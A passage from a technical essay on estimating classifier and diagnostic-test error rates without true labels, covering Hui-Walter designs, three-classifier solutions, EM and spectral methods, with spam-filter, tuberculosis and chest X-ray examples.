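| **Serology negative** | 2 | 35 |

Serology found infection in 77% of the refugees and the stool examination found it in 25%. If we ignore sampling error and apply the corner formulas for the rectangle, this table is compatible with any prevalence from 20% to 81%.

Joseph and colleagues consulted the literature and a panel of tropical disease specialists, who gave 95% ranges for each test's sensitivity and specificity. They converted each range to a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, with its mean at the middle of the range and a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the range's width. They gave the prevalence a uniform prior, which treats all values as equally plausible.

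To calculate the posterior, they used a *Gibbs sampler*, which alternates between two steps. Given trial values for the prevalence and error rates, it draws at random how many people in each cell are truly infected. Given those numbers, it draws new values for the prevalence and error rates, as if the true labels were known. After 500 warm-up cycles, the values from 20,000 further cycles approximate the posterior. The results, as medians with 95% intervals, were:

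| | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.50 (0.03–0.98) | 0.76 (0.52–0.91) |
| Stool sensitivity | 0.24 (0.07–0.47) | 0.31 (0.22–0.44) |
| Stool specificity | 0.95 (0.89–0.99) | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) |
| Serology sensitivity | 0.81 (0.63–0.92) | 0.89 (0.80–0.95) |
| Serology specificity | 0.72 (0.31–0.96) | 0.67 (0.36–0.95) |

The two specificities hardly changed, and their estimates mostly reflect what the specialists already believed. With a prevalence of 76%, only about 39 of the refugees were uninfected, while the prior for stool specificity carried as much weight as data from 75 uninfected people.

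The prevalence estimate seems to come more from the data, because its prior was uniform, but it also depends on the specialists' priors for the error rates. The lower end of the interval for prevalence was 0.52. It fell to 0.41 when Joseph and colleagues widened the prior ranges for the error rates by 0.10, and rose to 0.58 when they narrowed the ranges by the same amount. They recommend reporting results for several priors if experts disagree.

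The wide intervals are still preferable to false precision. Using serology alone, with priors for its error rates, Joseph and colleagues obtained an interval of 0.23 to 0.99 for prevalence. When they fixed its sensitivity at exactly 80% and its specificity at 70%, the interval shrank to between 0.78 and 0.99. The data were the same, so the extra precision came entirely from treating the error rates as known.

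Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, analysed the same refugees with uniform priors for all five quantities. The standard deviations of the two sensitivities were almost as large as their means, probably in part because uniform priors do not exclude the mirror solution. Ausvet's online calculator for Joseph and colleagues' method requires a prior for each of the five quantities. A user with no prior information about the error rates is unlikely to get a useful answer.

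### Why more data does not remove the prior

In most statistical problems, the influence of the prior fades as the data accumulate. Here part of it is permanent. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, studied exactly this model of two conditionally independent tests in one population. He separated what the data can determine, here p_A, p_B and a, from what they cannot. With unlimited data, the posterior mean of any quantity ψ, such as A's sensitivity, approaches

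E(ψ | p_A, p_B, a)

where the expectation uses only the prior. The data select the rectangle, and the prior alone decides how plausible each point inside it is.

For the two filters, this limit can be calculated. Suppose the provider uses uniform priors for all five unknowns, restricted to J above 0. With unlimited messages, the probability density over A's rectangle becomes proportional to

1 / [(s_A − p_A)(p_A − f_A)]

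The density is higher where s_A is low, so the posterior median for A's sensitivity is 0.76, below the true value of 0.9, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.99. For the prevalence, the median is 0.36 and the interval is 0.23 to 0.52. The mean accuracy is between 0.84 and 0.85 for both filters. A million more messages would leave these figures almost unchanged, and the provider would still not know that A is better.

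A uniform prior therefore favors some points over others that fit the data equally well, and which points it favors depends on which quantities the provider chose to treat as uniform. A provider who instead put uniform priors on the two accuracies would generally get a different estimate from the same table.

The same limit affects study planning. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, describe an attempt to design a new *Strongyloides* study that would narrow the 95% interval for prevalence from a width of about 0.4 to 0.1, using the first study's results as priors. No sample size could achieve this with the two tests, although a finite sample could reach a width of 0.3. Dendukuri and colleagues advise using informative priors for at least two of the unknowns, which matches the two missing constraints.

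A model that gives a single answer is not always preferable. According to Dendukuri and colleagues, Gustafson's work shows that a model the data can't fully determine, given a little real prior information, often does better than a simpler model the data can determine. In the filter example, assuming no false positives gives a precise prevalence of 0.562, far above the true value of 0.30. The interval from the uniform priors is wide but contains the true value.

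An analyst who is unsure of an assumption can also put some of the prior probability on a model that includes it and the rest on a model that does not. Gustafson (2020) examines such priors, under which the assumption "perhaps" holds. The provider might give equal errors a probability of 60% and spread the remaining 40% over the whole rectangle. Both models can fit the filters' table exactly, so even unlimited data would not show which one is right. The final estimate would still depend on the 60%, but readers could see that number and disagree with it.

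### What each route assumes and returns

The table applies each method to the two filters, whose true accuracies are 0.90 and 0.80, with a true prevalence of 0.30. Every row also assumes conditional independence and J above 0. The rows for known error rates and for equal errors in both classes recover the true values exactly because their extra assumptions hold in this example.

| Extra assumption | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Prevalence | What in the table would contradict it |
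|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | B's assumed rates lie outside its rectangle |
| Prevalence is 0.30 | 0.79–0.96 | 0.76–0.92 | 0.30 (assumed) | The assumed prevalence lies outside 0.198–0.562 |
| Prevalence is 0.30 and J is equal | 0.855 | 0.839 | 0.30 (assumed) | An estimated s or f lies outside 0 to 1 |
| Each filter errs equally in both classes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Positive rates on opposite sides of one half, or an estimate outside 0 to 1 |
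| One error rate for both filters and both classes | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.298 | Clearly different positive rates |
| No false positives | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.562 | Nothing, if c is above 0 |
| Uniform priors, unlimited data | 0.84–0.85 (mean) | 0.84–0.85 (mean) | 0.36 (0.23–0.52) | Nothing, if c is above 0 |

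## Comparing two populations with different prevalence

A provider who knows neither the filters' error rates nor the amount of spam can estimate both by adding a second group of messages. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives the method, which assumes that the two groups have different prevalences, that each filter has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups, and that the filters are conditionally independent.

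The groups share the four error rates and each has its own prevalence, so there are six unknowns. Each group's two-by-two table supplies three free numbers, which gives six observed numbers in total.

The second group can come from splitting existing data. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 messages went to addresses that appear on public web pages, and 500 went to private addresses. Half of the public group is spam, against 10% of the private group. The provider doesn't know these shares but can count the labels:

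| Group | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | p_A | p_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 45 | 45 | 85 | 325 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Public | 185 | 65 | 65 | 185 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All messages | 230 | 110 | 150 | 510 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

### Solving for the error rates

The equation (s_A − p_A)(p_B − f_B) = c holds in each group, with that group's own positive rates and covariance. Let q be the share of messages that both filters flag, so that c = q − p_A p_B. Multiplying out the brackets gives

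p_B s_A + p_A f_B − s_A f_B = q

For the private and public groups, this is

0.26 s_A + 0.18 f_B − s_A f_B = 0.09

0.50 s_A + 0.50 f_B − s_A f_B = 0.37

Subtracting the first from the second removes the product s_A f_B and leaves 0.24 s_A + 0.32 f_B = 0.28, or f_B = 0.875 − 0.75 s_A. Putting this back into the first equation gives

s_A² − s_A + 0.09 = 0

The solutions are s_A = 0.9 with f_B = 0.2, and s_A = 0.1 with f_B = 0.8. Requiring J above 0 excludes the second, which is the mirror solution. Because the mirror solution swaps each filter's sensitivity with its false positive rate, it also gives A's true false positive rate, 0.1, and B's true sensitivity, 0.8. The prevalence is π = (p_A − f_A)/J_A, which gives 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 for private mail and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for public mail.

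For any two groups, numbered 1 and 2, let Δ stand for the value in group 2 minus the value in group 1. The quadratic is

Δp_B s² − (Δq + p_A1 p_B2 − p_A2 p_B1) s + (p_A1 q_2 − p_A2 q_1) = 0

Its larger root is s_A and its smaller root is f_A. B's rates are then f_B = (Δq − Δp_B s_A)/Δp_A and s_B = (Δq − Δp_B f_A)/Δp_A.

Geometrically, the point (p_A, p_B, q) moves along a straight line as prevalence rises, and two groups are enough to determine that line. Conditional independence makes the covariance of the labels, q − p_A p_B, zero in a group that is all spam or all good mail, so the method extends the line in both directions until the covariance reaches zero. The positive rates p_A and p_B are the two sensitivities at the all-spam end and the two false positive rates at the other.

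From private to public mail, A's positive rate rises by 0.32 and B's by 0.24. If each filter's error rates are the same in both groups, each rise equals that filter's J times the difference in prevalence, so J_A is 4/3 of J_B. This ratio doesn't depend on conditional independence, so it holds even if the filters share many errors. It gives the provider evidence that A is the better filter, at least as measured by J.

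### The tuberculosis data

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. A person tests positive if they have a hardened swelling larger than a fixed size after 48 hours. The first population was 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, and the second was 1,322 people from a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium.

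| Population | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

Let A be the Mantoux test and B the Tine test. In the school district, p_A = 18/555 = 0.0324, p_B = 23/555 = 0.0414 and q = 14/555 = 0.0252. The corresponding figures for the sanatorium are 0.6944, 0.6989 and 0.6710. Subtracting one population's equation from the other's gives

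0.6575 s_A + 0.6620 f_B = 0.6457

and the quadratic, divided through by Δp_B, is

s² − 0.9728 s + 0.00646 = 0

Its roots are 0.9661 and 0.0067. The first is the Mantoux test's sensitivity and the second its false positive rate. The remaining rates follow as before, and all six values match the published estimates:

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mantoux false positive rate | 0.0067 | 0.0038 |
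| Mantoux miss rate (1 − s) | 0.0339 | 0.0069 |
| Tine false positive rate | 0.0159 | 0.0056 |
| Tine miss rate (1 − s) | 0.0312 | 0.0062 |
| Prevalence, school district | 0.0268 | 0.0071 |
| Prevalence, sanatorium | 0.7168 | 0.0128 |

When the prevalences are this far apart, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. In 1969, Greenberg and Jekel suggested estimating a new test's false positive rate where the disease is rare and its miss rate where the disease is common. If we treat the Mantoux test as error-free, the Tine test's false positive rate in the school district is 9/537 = 0.0168, and its miss rate in the sanatorium is 31/918 = 0.0338. Hui and Walter's method is most useful when no such extreme populations are available.

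Hui and Walter could also check their estimates against other researchers' results for 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test missed 3.3%. Hui and Walter's estimates were 3.4% and 3.1%, and the differences are well within sampling error. However, these results come from the same 1962 publication as the sanatorium data, so some people may be in both samples.

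The check supports the estimated sensitivities, but patients with confirmed disease provide no information about false positives. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The Mantoux and Tine tests both measure the skin's reaction to tuberculin, so a healthy person who reacts to one may well react to the other. In the school district, 14 people reacted to both. Given the estimated error rates, only about 0.06 healthy people would be expected to do so, so under the model practically all 14 are true cases. If several of them were healthy, the real false positive rates would be higher than the estimates and the real prevalence lower.

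The method may therefore have estimated how accurately the tests detect sensitivity to tuberculin, rather than tuberculosis itself. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, warn that the choice of tests and populations determines what the "positive" class means. In their example from parasitology, the positive class turns out to be animals or people with adult worms in the gut, when the intended target was infection. They recommend drawing a diagram of the biological steps between the disease and each test result to find where the tests' paths diverge. Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005), in *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach*, compared the method's estimates with standard ones and concluded that the method may be more useful for assessing agreement than diagnostic performance.

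### Why a perfect fit is not evidence

Hui and Walter's estimates reproduce the tuberculosis tables exactly, but this is not evidence for the model's assumptions. Six adjustable quantities can almost always match six observed numbers, which leaves no degrees of freedom to test the model.

Data can still contradict the model. If A's positive rate rises from one group to the other while B's falls, the two filters can't both have J above 0. The quadratic may also have no real roots, or roots outside 0 to 1. For such cases, Hui and Walter recommend searching numerically for the best-fitting values within the permitted range. This search gives possible error rates even when the unrestricted solution is impossible, so an analyst should check the unrestricted solution first.

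More groups would provide a partial test. *Chapter 7 Multiple populations*, from an online course on these models, calls the two-group version "barely identifiable". A third group adds three observed numbers and one unknown, for a total of nine observed numbers and seven unknowns.

The two extra numbers test whether all three groups lie on the same straight line, as they must if the error rates are constant. They provide little evidence about conditional independence, because dependent labels also produce a straight line if the dependence within each class is the same in every group. Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005), in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, found that without conditional independence the model has no unique solution and that adding populations does not help. Denwood and colleagues likewise advise against ever including dependence in a model with two tests. The count in the course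 chapter's table for dependent tests is therefore misleading. The table lists nine unknowns and nine observed numbers for three populations, and the chapter concludes that the analyst needs no prior information.

Spare degrees of freedom do not rule out the mirror solution either. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of tuberculin and defined antigen skin tests*, tested 543 buffaloes from 49 farms with three skin tests for bovine tuberculosis. They also fitted a mirrored version of their model, in which every test had a sensitivity close to zero, and its fit was indistinguishable from that of the versions they considered plausible.

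### When the prevalences are close together

If the two groups have the same prevalence, their tables differ only by chance. The second equation then repeats the first, so the provider is left with the same rectangle of solutions that a single dataset gives.

The estimates become unstable well before that point. Suppose the provider had found a weaker split, with 25% spam in one group of 500 and 35% in the other. The method would still return the right answer if the observed shares exactly matched their expected values. But if the number of messages flagged by both filters in the group with more spam were five higher than expected, with each filter's total unchanged, A's estimated sensitivity would rise from 0.90 to an impossible 1.03. A difference of five messages is about one standard deviation, so it often happens by chance. With the split between 10% and 50% spam, the same difference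 would raise the estimate only to 0.94.

Toft and colleagues showed by simulation that the size of the gap in prevalence affects how precise the estimates are. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when prevalences are similar.

Splitting a single sample at random does not help, because the parts have the same prevalence except for sampling error, so k parts still provide only three independent numbers. Erdfelder and Moshagen (2013) made this point in *Conjoint measurement of disorder prevalence, test sensitivity, and test specificity*, replying to Botella and colleagues, who had suggested dividing a large sample at random and treating the parts as different populations. Erdfelder and Moshagen recommend splitting on a third variable, such as age group or profession, if prevalence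 differs between the resulting groups but the error rates do not.

An interval can be narrow even when the split is uninformative. *Chapter 8 Exercise 3*, from the same online course, uses two pregnancy tests for dairy cows, ultrasound and a laboratory test called PAG. The PAG test was positive for 56%, 53% and 56% of the cows in three herds. With uninformative priors, the model still estimated ultrasound's sensitivity at 0.96, with a 95% interval of 0.91 to 1.00. The course attributes this to how rarely the tests disagreed. In the first herd, they disagreed on 11 of 262 cows, and the rectangle from that herd alone puts ultrasound's sensitivity above 0.93.

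Comparing the herds gave little information about which test was wrong when the two disagreed. Across the three herds, 21 cows were positive on PAG and negative on ultrasound. With a prior that ultrasound misses about 10% of pregnancies, the model attributed most of these disagreements to ultrasound errors. With uninformative priors, it divided them more evenly between the tests. The course suggests splitting the cows into groups whose pregnancy rates differ more, such as cows on their first or second insemination and cows that have needed three or more.

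### When the error rates differ between groups

Suppose only A's sensitivity differs. It is s_high in the group with the higher prevalence, π_high, and s_low in the group with the lower prevalence, π_low. Solving the equations with unlimited data then gives

estimated s_A = s_high + (s_high − s_low) × π_low(1 − π_high) / (π_high − π_low)

The estimate starts from the sensitivity in the high-prevalence group and moves away from the one in the low-prevalence group, so it is not an average of the two.

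If filter A catches 90% of spam to public addresses but only 70% of spam to private ones, the fraction is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 and A's estimated sensitivity is 0.925, which is higher than its sensitivity in either group. The method also estimates B's false positive rate as 0.22 instead of 0.20, and the share of spam in private mail as 7% instead of 10%. If A's two sensitivities were reversed, its estimated sensitivity would be 0.675, which is too low for both groups.

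A small gap in prevalence greatly increases this error. With 25% spam in the first group and 35% in the second, the fraction is 1.625, so sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.90 would produce a sensitivity estimate of 0.98.

Simulations are consistent with this formula. Toft and colleagues found that when a test's sensitivity differs between populations, the estimate can be biased towards its value in the population with the highest prevalence. Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*, found that the estimate was close to a weighted average of the test's sensitivities in the two populations only when one test was perfectly specific. This makes sense if B is the perfectly specific test and the model includes that fact, because the model can then estimate A's sensitivity from B's positives alone, which gives more weight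 to the population with more positives. When neither test was perfectly specific, the estimate was either above both true sensitivities or below both. The only solution that Branscum and colleagues knew of was to add prior information about at least two of the unknowns.

The requirements for a good split often conflict, because a larger gap in prevalence makes the calculation more stable but may also mean that the groups differ more in other ways. In medicine, changes in a test's performance between groups of patients are called the *spectrum effect*. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016), a test developed in a high-prevalence population will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where prevalence is lower. For instance, people in a hospital clinic may have more advanced disease than people found by screening, and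 advanced disease is often easier to detect.

Broyles and Myers (2005), in *Comparing diagnostic tests without a gold standard*, simulated pairs of populations of 250 people each, one with prevalence below 50% and one above. When the assumptions held, average bias was at most 0.01. They then made the tests correlated within each true class and added a factor that lowered one test's specificity in some people. Average bias rose above 0.10, and the 95% intervals contained the true values only 10% to 58% of the time. The model's description of the tests' relative performance was still correct 96% of the time, as it was when the assumptions held. This may be partly because the ratio of the two J values depends only on the changes in positive rates, which correlation between the tests does not affect.

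### Choosing a split for classifiers

A suitable splitting variable helps predict whether a message is spam but gives no further information about either filter's label once the message's true class is known.

The split by type of address could meet this condition. Spammers collect addresses from web pages, so public addresses receive more spam. If spammers send the same messages to every address they collect, and neither filter uses the recipient's address, each filter should catch the same fraction of spam in both groups. But the false positive rates would differ if public addresses receive many enquiries from strangers, and these look more like spam than messages from colleagues do.

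Splitting the mail by whether it contains links would be a bad choice if filter A treats links as suspicious. Suppose again that spam makes up 10% of the mail without links and 50% of the mail with links. A still catches 90% of spam in both groups, but it wrongly flags 5% of good mail without links and 19% of good mail with links. Its false positive rate over all the mail is 10%, as before. The method would estimate that rate at 3% and B's sensitivity at 71% instead of 80%, and there would be no sign of the error in the two tables.

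More generally, the provider should avoid splitting on any of a classifier's inputs or on its output. For example, among the messages that A flagged, A's sensitivity and false positive rate are both 1.

Demographic splits need the same care. Hui and Walter suggested using males and females, or different age groups, as the two populations. Walter and Irwig later wrote that age would be a poor choice for breast cancer screening, because breast tissue changes with age and mammography's error rates may change with it.

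A variable that meets all the conditions is effectively a third conditionally independent classifier. A rule that flagged all mail to public addresses would catch 83% of the spam and wrongly flag 36% of the good mail. This would be a bad spam filter, but its J of 0.48 is high enough to help estimate the accuracy of A and B.

### Applications to classifiers

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tested the method on two public datasets for which they had the true labels. The first describes breast tumours, some malignant and some benign. They divided the tumours into two groups by a statistical clustering of measurements such as radius and texture. The second is US census data, for which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and they split it by sex. In each case they trained two classifiers on different columns of the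 data to make the errors more independent. The estimates were:

| Data and classifier | False positive rate, estimated | True | Miss rate, estimated | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, random forest | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.310 | 0.211 |
| Tumours, support vector machine | 0.101 | 0.132 | 0.453 | 0.451 |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.008 | 0.058 | 0.392 | 0.554 |
| Income, random forest | 0.010 | 0.094 | 0.207 | 0.477 |

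Slote and Lee describe the results as promising for rough estimates. That seems fair for the tumour classifiers' error rates, which were all inside their 95% intervals. The estimated shares of malignant tumours were much less accurate, at 82% and 4% for the two groups against true shares of 64% and 12%. For the income data, all four error rates were too low and outside their intervals, and the false positive rates were too low by a factor of seven to nine.

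The published counts show that both splits violated the assumption of equal error rates. If the logistic regression had the same error rates for men and women, it would have flagged about 214 of the 2,126 women in the test data and 774 of the 4,387 men. It flagged 123 women and 866 men. The gap between positive rates was 14 percentage points, but the true difference in income explains only about 8. Under the model, a larger gap in positive rates implies a higher J or a larger difference in prevalence, so the classifier looked better than it was. Errors shared by the two classifiers may have added to the bias. In the tumour data, equal error rates would have led the random forest to flag about 97 tumours in one group and 22 in the other, but it flagged 109 and 10.

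With two classifiers and two groups, a goodness-of-fit test can't check conditional independence, as Slote and Lee suggest it can, because the model has no spare degrees of freedom. They also give formulas for updating the estimates as new items arrive. These are worth trying on the tuberculosis data before use, since the printed formula for prevalence gives 2.2% for the school district instead of 2.7%.

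Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, had already restated the method for data scientists. Evans describes the two tables as eight pieces of information for six unknowns, but only six are independent.

Evans allows the second dataset to be "contrived", so a user could build one with a very different prevalence, but only without changing how hard the positive and negative items are to classify. Evans considers constant error rates a reasonable assumption because an adequately trained classifier should keep its accuracy in use, at least at first. But one reason the paper gives for re-evaluating a classifier is that the data may have drifted since training. Using old data as one population and new data as the other would assume that the error rates had not changed, which is what the user wants to find out.

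## Adding a third classifier

The rule that flags all mail to public addresses can serve as a third classifier, filter C. It flags 500 of the 1,000 messages, and the tables for private and public mail give the counts for all eight combinations of the three labels. Because the eight shares sum to 1, only seven can vary freely. Three conditionally independent classifiers also have seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three false positive rates.

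The provider could equally use an actual spam filter for C and would then have no need to split the mail.

### Solving for the error rates and the prevalence

Under conditional independence, each pair of classifiers has a covariance of the same form:

c_AB = π(1 − π)J_A J_B

c_AC = π(1 − π)J_A J_C

c_BC = π(1 − π)J_B J_C

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes J_B and J_C:

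J_A² = c_AB c_AC / [π(1 − π)c_BC]

Filters A and C flag 250 messages in common, so c_AC = 0.25 − 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.08. Filters B and C also flag 250 in common, so c_BC = 0.25 − 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.06. Combining these with c_AB = 0.1008 gives J_A² = 0.1344 / [π(1 − π)].

The provider can rank A and B without knowing π, because J_A/J_B = c_AC/c_BC = 4/3. Comparing private and public mail gives the same ratio, and neither method depends on c_AB.

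The prevalence comes from the pattern of all three labels. Code a flag as 1 and a non-flag as 0, and let t be the average of (A − p_A)(B − p_B)(C − p_C) over all messages. This three-way covariance can be calculated from the counts:

t = P(all three flag) − p_A P(B and C flag) − p_B P(A and C flag) − p_C P(A and B flag) + 2p_A p_B p_C

For the three filters, t = 0.185 − 0.085 − 0.095 − 0.115 + 0.1292 = 0.0192. Under conditional independence it also equals

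t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)J_A J_B J_C

When spam is in the minority, a few messages with several flags lie far above the average and many messages with none lie slightly below it, so t is positive. At a prevalence of one half the two sides balance and t is 0. Using the three covariances to eliminate the J's leaves

π = ½ [1 − t / √(4c_AB c_AC c_BC + t²)]

In the example, π = ½ (1 − 0.0192/0.048) = 0.3. Then J_A² = 0.1344/0.21 = 0.64 and J_A = 0.8, so s_A = p_A + (1 − π)J_A = 0.9 and f_A = p_A − πJ_A = 0.1. The same steps recover the error rates of B and C. Changing the minus sign in the formula for π to a plus gives the mirror solution, π = 0.7.

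As before, each J must be nonzero. If filter C is unrelated to the truth, the formula for J_A² becomes 0/0, and a weak C makes the estimates noisy.

The method also depends heavily on conditional independence. *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) counts 2^(n+1) − 1 unknowns for n classifiers with unrestricted dependence. With three classifiers, there are 15 unknowns but only 7 observed numbers, and a fourth raises these to 31 and 15.

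The simpler formula of Platanios and colleagues needs only the three agreement rates, but it assumes that errors are independent when all items are pooled. The rates are 0.74 for A and B, 0.66 for A and C, and 0.62 for B and C, so A's error rate is e_A = ½ [1 − √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24)] = 0.1. This answer is exact because A and B each err equally often on spam and good mail. The formula does not give the prevalence or separate error rates for the two classes.

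### Three radiologists and 1,692 X-rays

Walter and Irwig applied the three-classifier model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently judged whether each film showed thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

| Readers who reported thickening | Men |
|---|---|
| None | 1,513 |
| Only reader 1 | 23 |
| Only reader 2 | 59 |
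| Only reader 3 | 21 |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 |
| All three | 34 |

The covariances are 0.0236 for readers 1 and 2, 0.0287 for readers 1 and 3, and 0.0232 for readers 2 and 3. The three-way covariance is 0.0156. The formulas give a prevalence of 0.054 and the error rates in the first two rows below, which match Walter and Irwig's maximum likelihood estimates.

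| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Miss rate (1 − s) | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.251 |
| Miss rate if the majority is always right | 0.145 | 0.250 | 0.158 |

Taking the majority verdict as the truth makes every reader look better at finding cases. At least two readers reported thickening in 76 men, but the model estimates that about 92 had it and that two or more readers missed about 18 of those. Majority-vote scoring counts these 18 men as healthy, so it doesn't treat missing them as an error.

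The estimated miss rates are imprecise because there are few true cases. Walter and Irwig give standard errors between 0.11 and 0.17. These seem too large, since a recalculation from the eight counts gives about 0.065 for each reader. Even with the smaller standard error, reader 1's miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.36.

Reader 2 appears to be the least accurate. Walter and Irwig suggest that this reader may have used different criteria, but that the results are also consistent with shared errors by readers 1 and 3. The covariance between readers 1 and 3 exceeds the other two pairwise covariances by about 0.005, which corresponds to roughly nine men. If a shared habit of reading explained those nine joint reports, all three readers would have about the same J, and reader 2 would differ mainly in reporting thickening more readily. The model fits the counts exactly, which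 leaves no degrees of freedom to test this explanation.

### Expectation-maximisation

Dawid and Skene estimated their anaesthetists' error rates with *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between guessing the true labels and estimating the error rates. It usually starts from the majority vote. For the X-rays, the steps are:

1. Treat the majority verdict as the truth and calculate the prevalence and each reader's s and f.
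2. For each man, calculate the probability of thickening given his three labels. This is πL₁ / [πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀], where L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of those labels for a man with and without thickening. Under conditional independence, each is a product of three terms, one for each reader.
3. Re-estimate the rates with these probabilities as fractional cases. The new prevalence is their average, and reader 1's new sensitivity is the share of their total that belongs to men whom reader 1 flagged.
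4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Reader 1 alone flagged 23 men. The majority vote gives each of them a probability of 0 of being a true case. That probability rises to 0.10 after the first pass through step 2 and to 0.27 at the maximum likelihood solution, so about six of the 23 count as true cases that the other two readers missed.

Each round of EM either increases the likelihood (the probability of the observed labels under the current estimates) or leaves it unchanged. Parisi and colleagues note that EM often stops at a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different solution would fit better. The result therefore depends on the starting point. The direct formulas avoid this problem with exactly three classifiers, so EM is more useful when there are more than three and no single setting fits all the counts.

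### The spectral method

Ten classifiers have 45 covariances, and each J affects nine of them. The method of Parisi and colleagues uses all 45 together, arranged in a square table with a row and a column for each classifier. Under conditional independence, the entry for classifiers i and j is v_i v_j, where v_i = √(π(1 − π)) J_i.

The diagonal entries do not follow this pattern, because each is a classifier's covariance with itself, so Parisi and colleagues replace them. They take logarithms, which turn each product into a sum, log v_i + log v_j, and find the values that best fit all the pairs by least squares. They then set the diagonal entry for classifier i to v_i². The leading eigenvector of the completed table gives the numbers whose pairwise products best reproduce it, apart from a common scale. These numbers are proportional to the J's, so sorting them ranks the classifiers. For three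 classifiers, the method reduces to v_A² = c_AB c_AC / c_BC, which is the earlier formula for J_A² without the prevalence.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extend the method from ranking classifiers to estimating their sensitivities and specificities. This requires the prevalence π, which they estimate in two ways. One is to fit the three-way covariances of all triples by least squares. The other is to try many values of π, compute the error rates each implies, and keep the value with the highest likelihood. Searching over π alone is much easier than searching over all the error rates at once.

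In simulations with ten independent classifiers, the search over π was more accurate than the least-squares fit. Jaffe and colleagues also proved that the error of the least-squares estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. An estimate of prevalence from a sample would improve no faster even with the true labels.

### Impossible answers as a warning

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues write the eight observed shares as polynomials in the seven unknowns and eliminate unknowns until only a quadratic equation in π remains. Its two roots are the values of π in the solution and its mirror. Corrada-Emmanuel's 2023 formula for π is the same as the one above, up to the mirror.

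The main advantage of an exact solution is that it can produce impossible results when its assumptions are wrong. If one covariance is negative and the other two are positive, J_A² is negative and no real solution exists. A sensitivity may also come out above 1. Unless they are due to sampling error, such results show that the classifiers are not conditionally independent. EM and majority voting always return rates between 0 and 1, so this check isn't possible with them.

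Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tested the solution on three public datasets, with three classifiers for each. The accuracies on the more common class were:

| Dataset | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 0.887, 0.885, 0.863 | 0.884, 0.880, 0.864 |
| Ring | 0.673, 0.602, 0.610 | 0.709, 0.703, 0.708 |
| Mushroom | 0.948, 0.877, 0.732 | 0.814, 0.798, 0.782 |

On the other class in the mushroom data, the estimate for one classifier was 1.001, when its true accuracy was 0.916. An accuracy above 1 is impossible, so this estimate is evidence that the classifiers are dependent. However, possible estimates are not evidence of independence. The ring data produced no impossible values, but two estimates were about 10 percentage points too low and the estimated prevalence was 0.574 instead of 0.505. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues count ring as a success, which seems generous.

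For four classifiers, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues propose a further check: solve each of the four possible trios and compare the results. They applied it to four systems that identify users for online advertising, where nobody knew the true identities. The trios' estimates of the share of new users were all between 79.6% and 80.0%. They take this consistency as strong evidence of independent errors, though they present the general claim as an unproved conjecture. The check can't rule out that all four classifiers share a wrong target, such as bulk mail instead of spam, because four filters that made independent errors in identifying bulk mail would also give consistent estimates.

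### Choosing the least dependent solution

Platanios and colleagues developed a method for classifiers whose errors are not independent. Many combinations of individual and shared error rates fit the observed agreement rates. Their method chooses the combination that minimises

Σ (e_S − product of the individual error rates in S)²

where the sum runs over every group S of two or more classifiers and e_S is the share of items that the whole group gets wrong. They also require every individual error rate to be below one half.

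The researchers tested the method on the Never-Ending Language Learner, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "beverage". Four classifiers categorized each phrase, one using its spelling and the others using the adjectives, verbs or other words near it on web pages. For each of 15 categories, the researchers had about 20,000 phrases with known labels. They calculated the agreement rates on these phrases without the labels, which they used only to check the estimated error rates.

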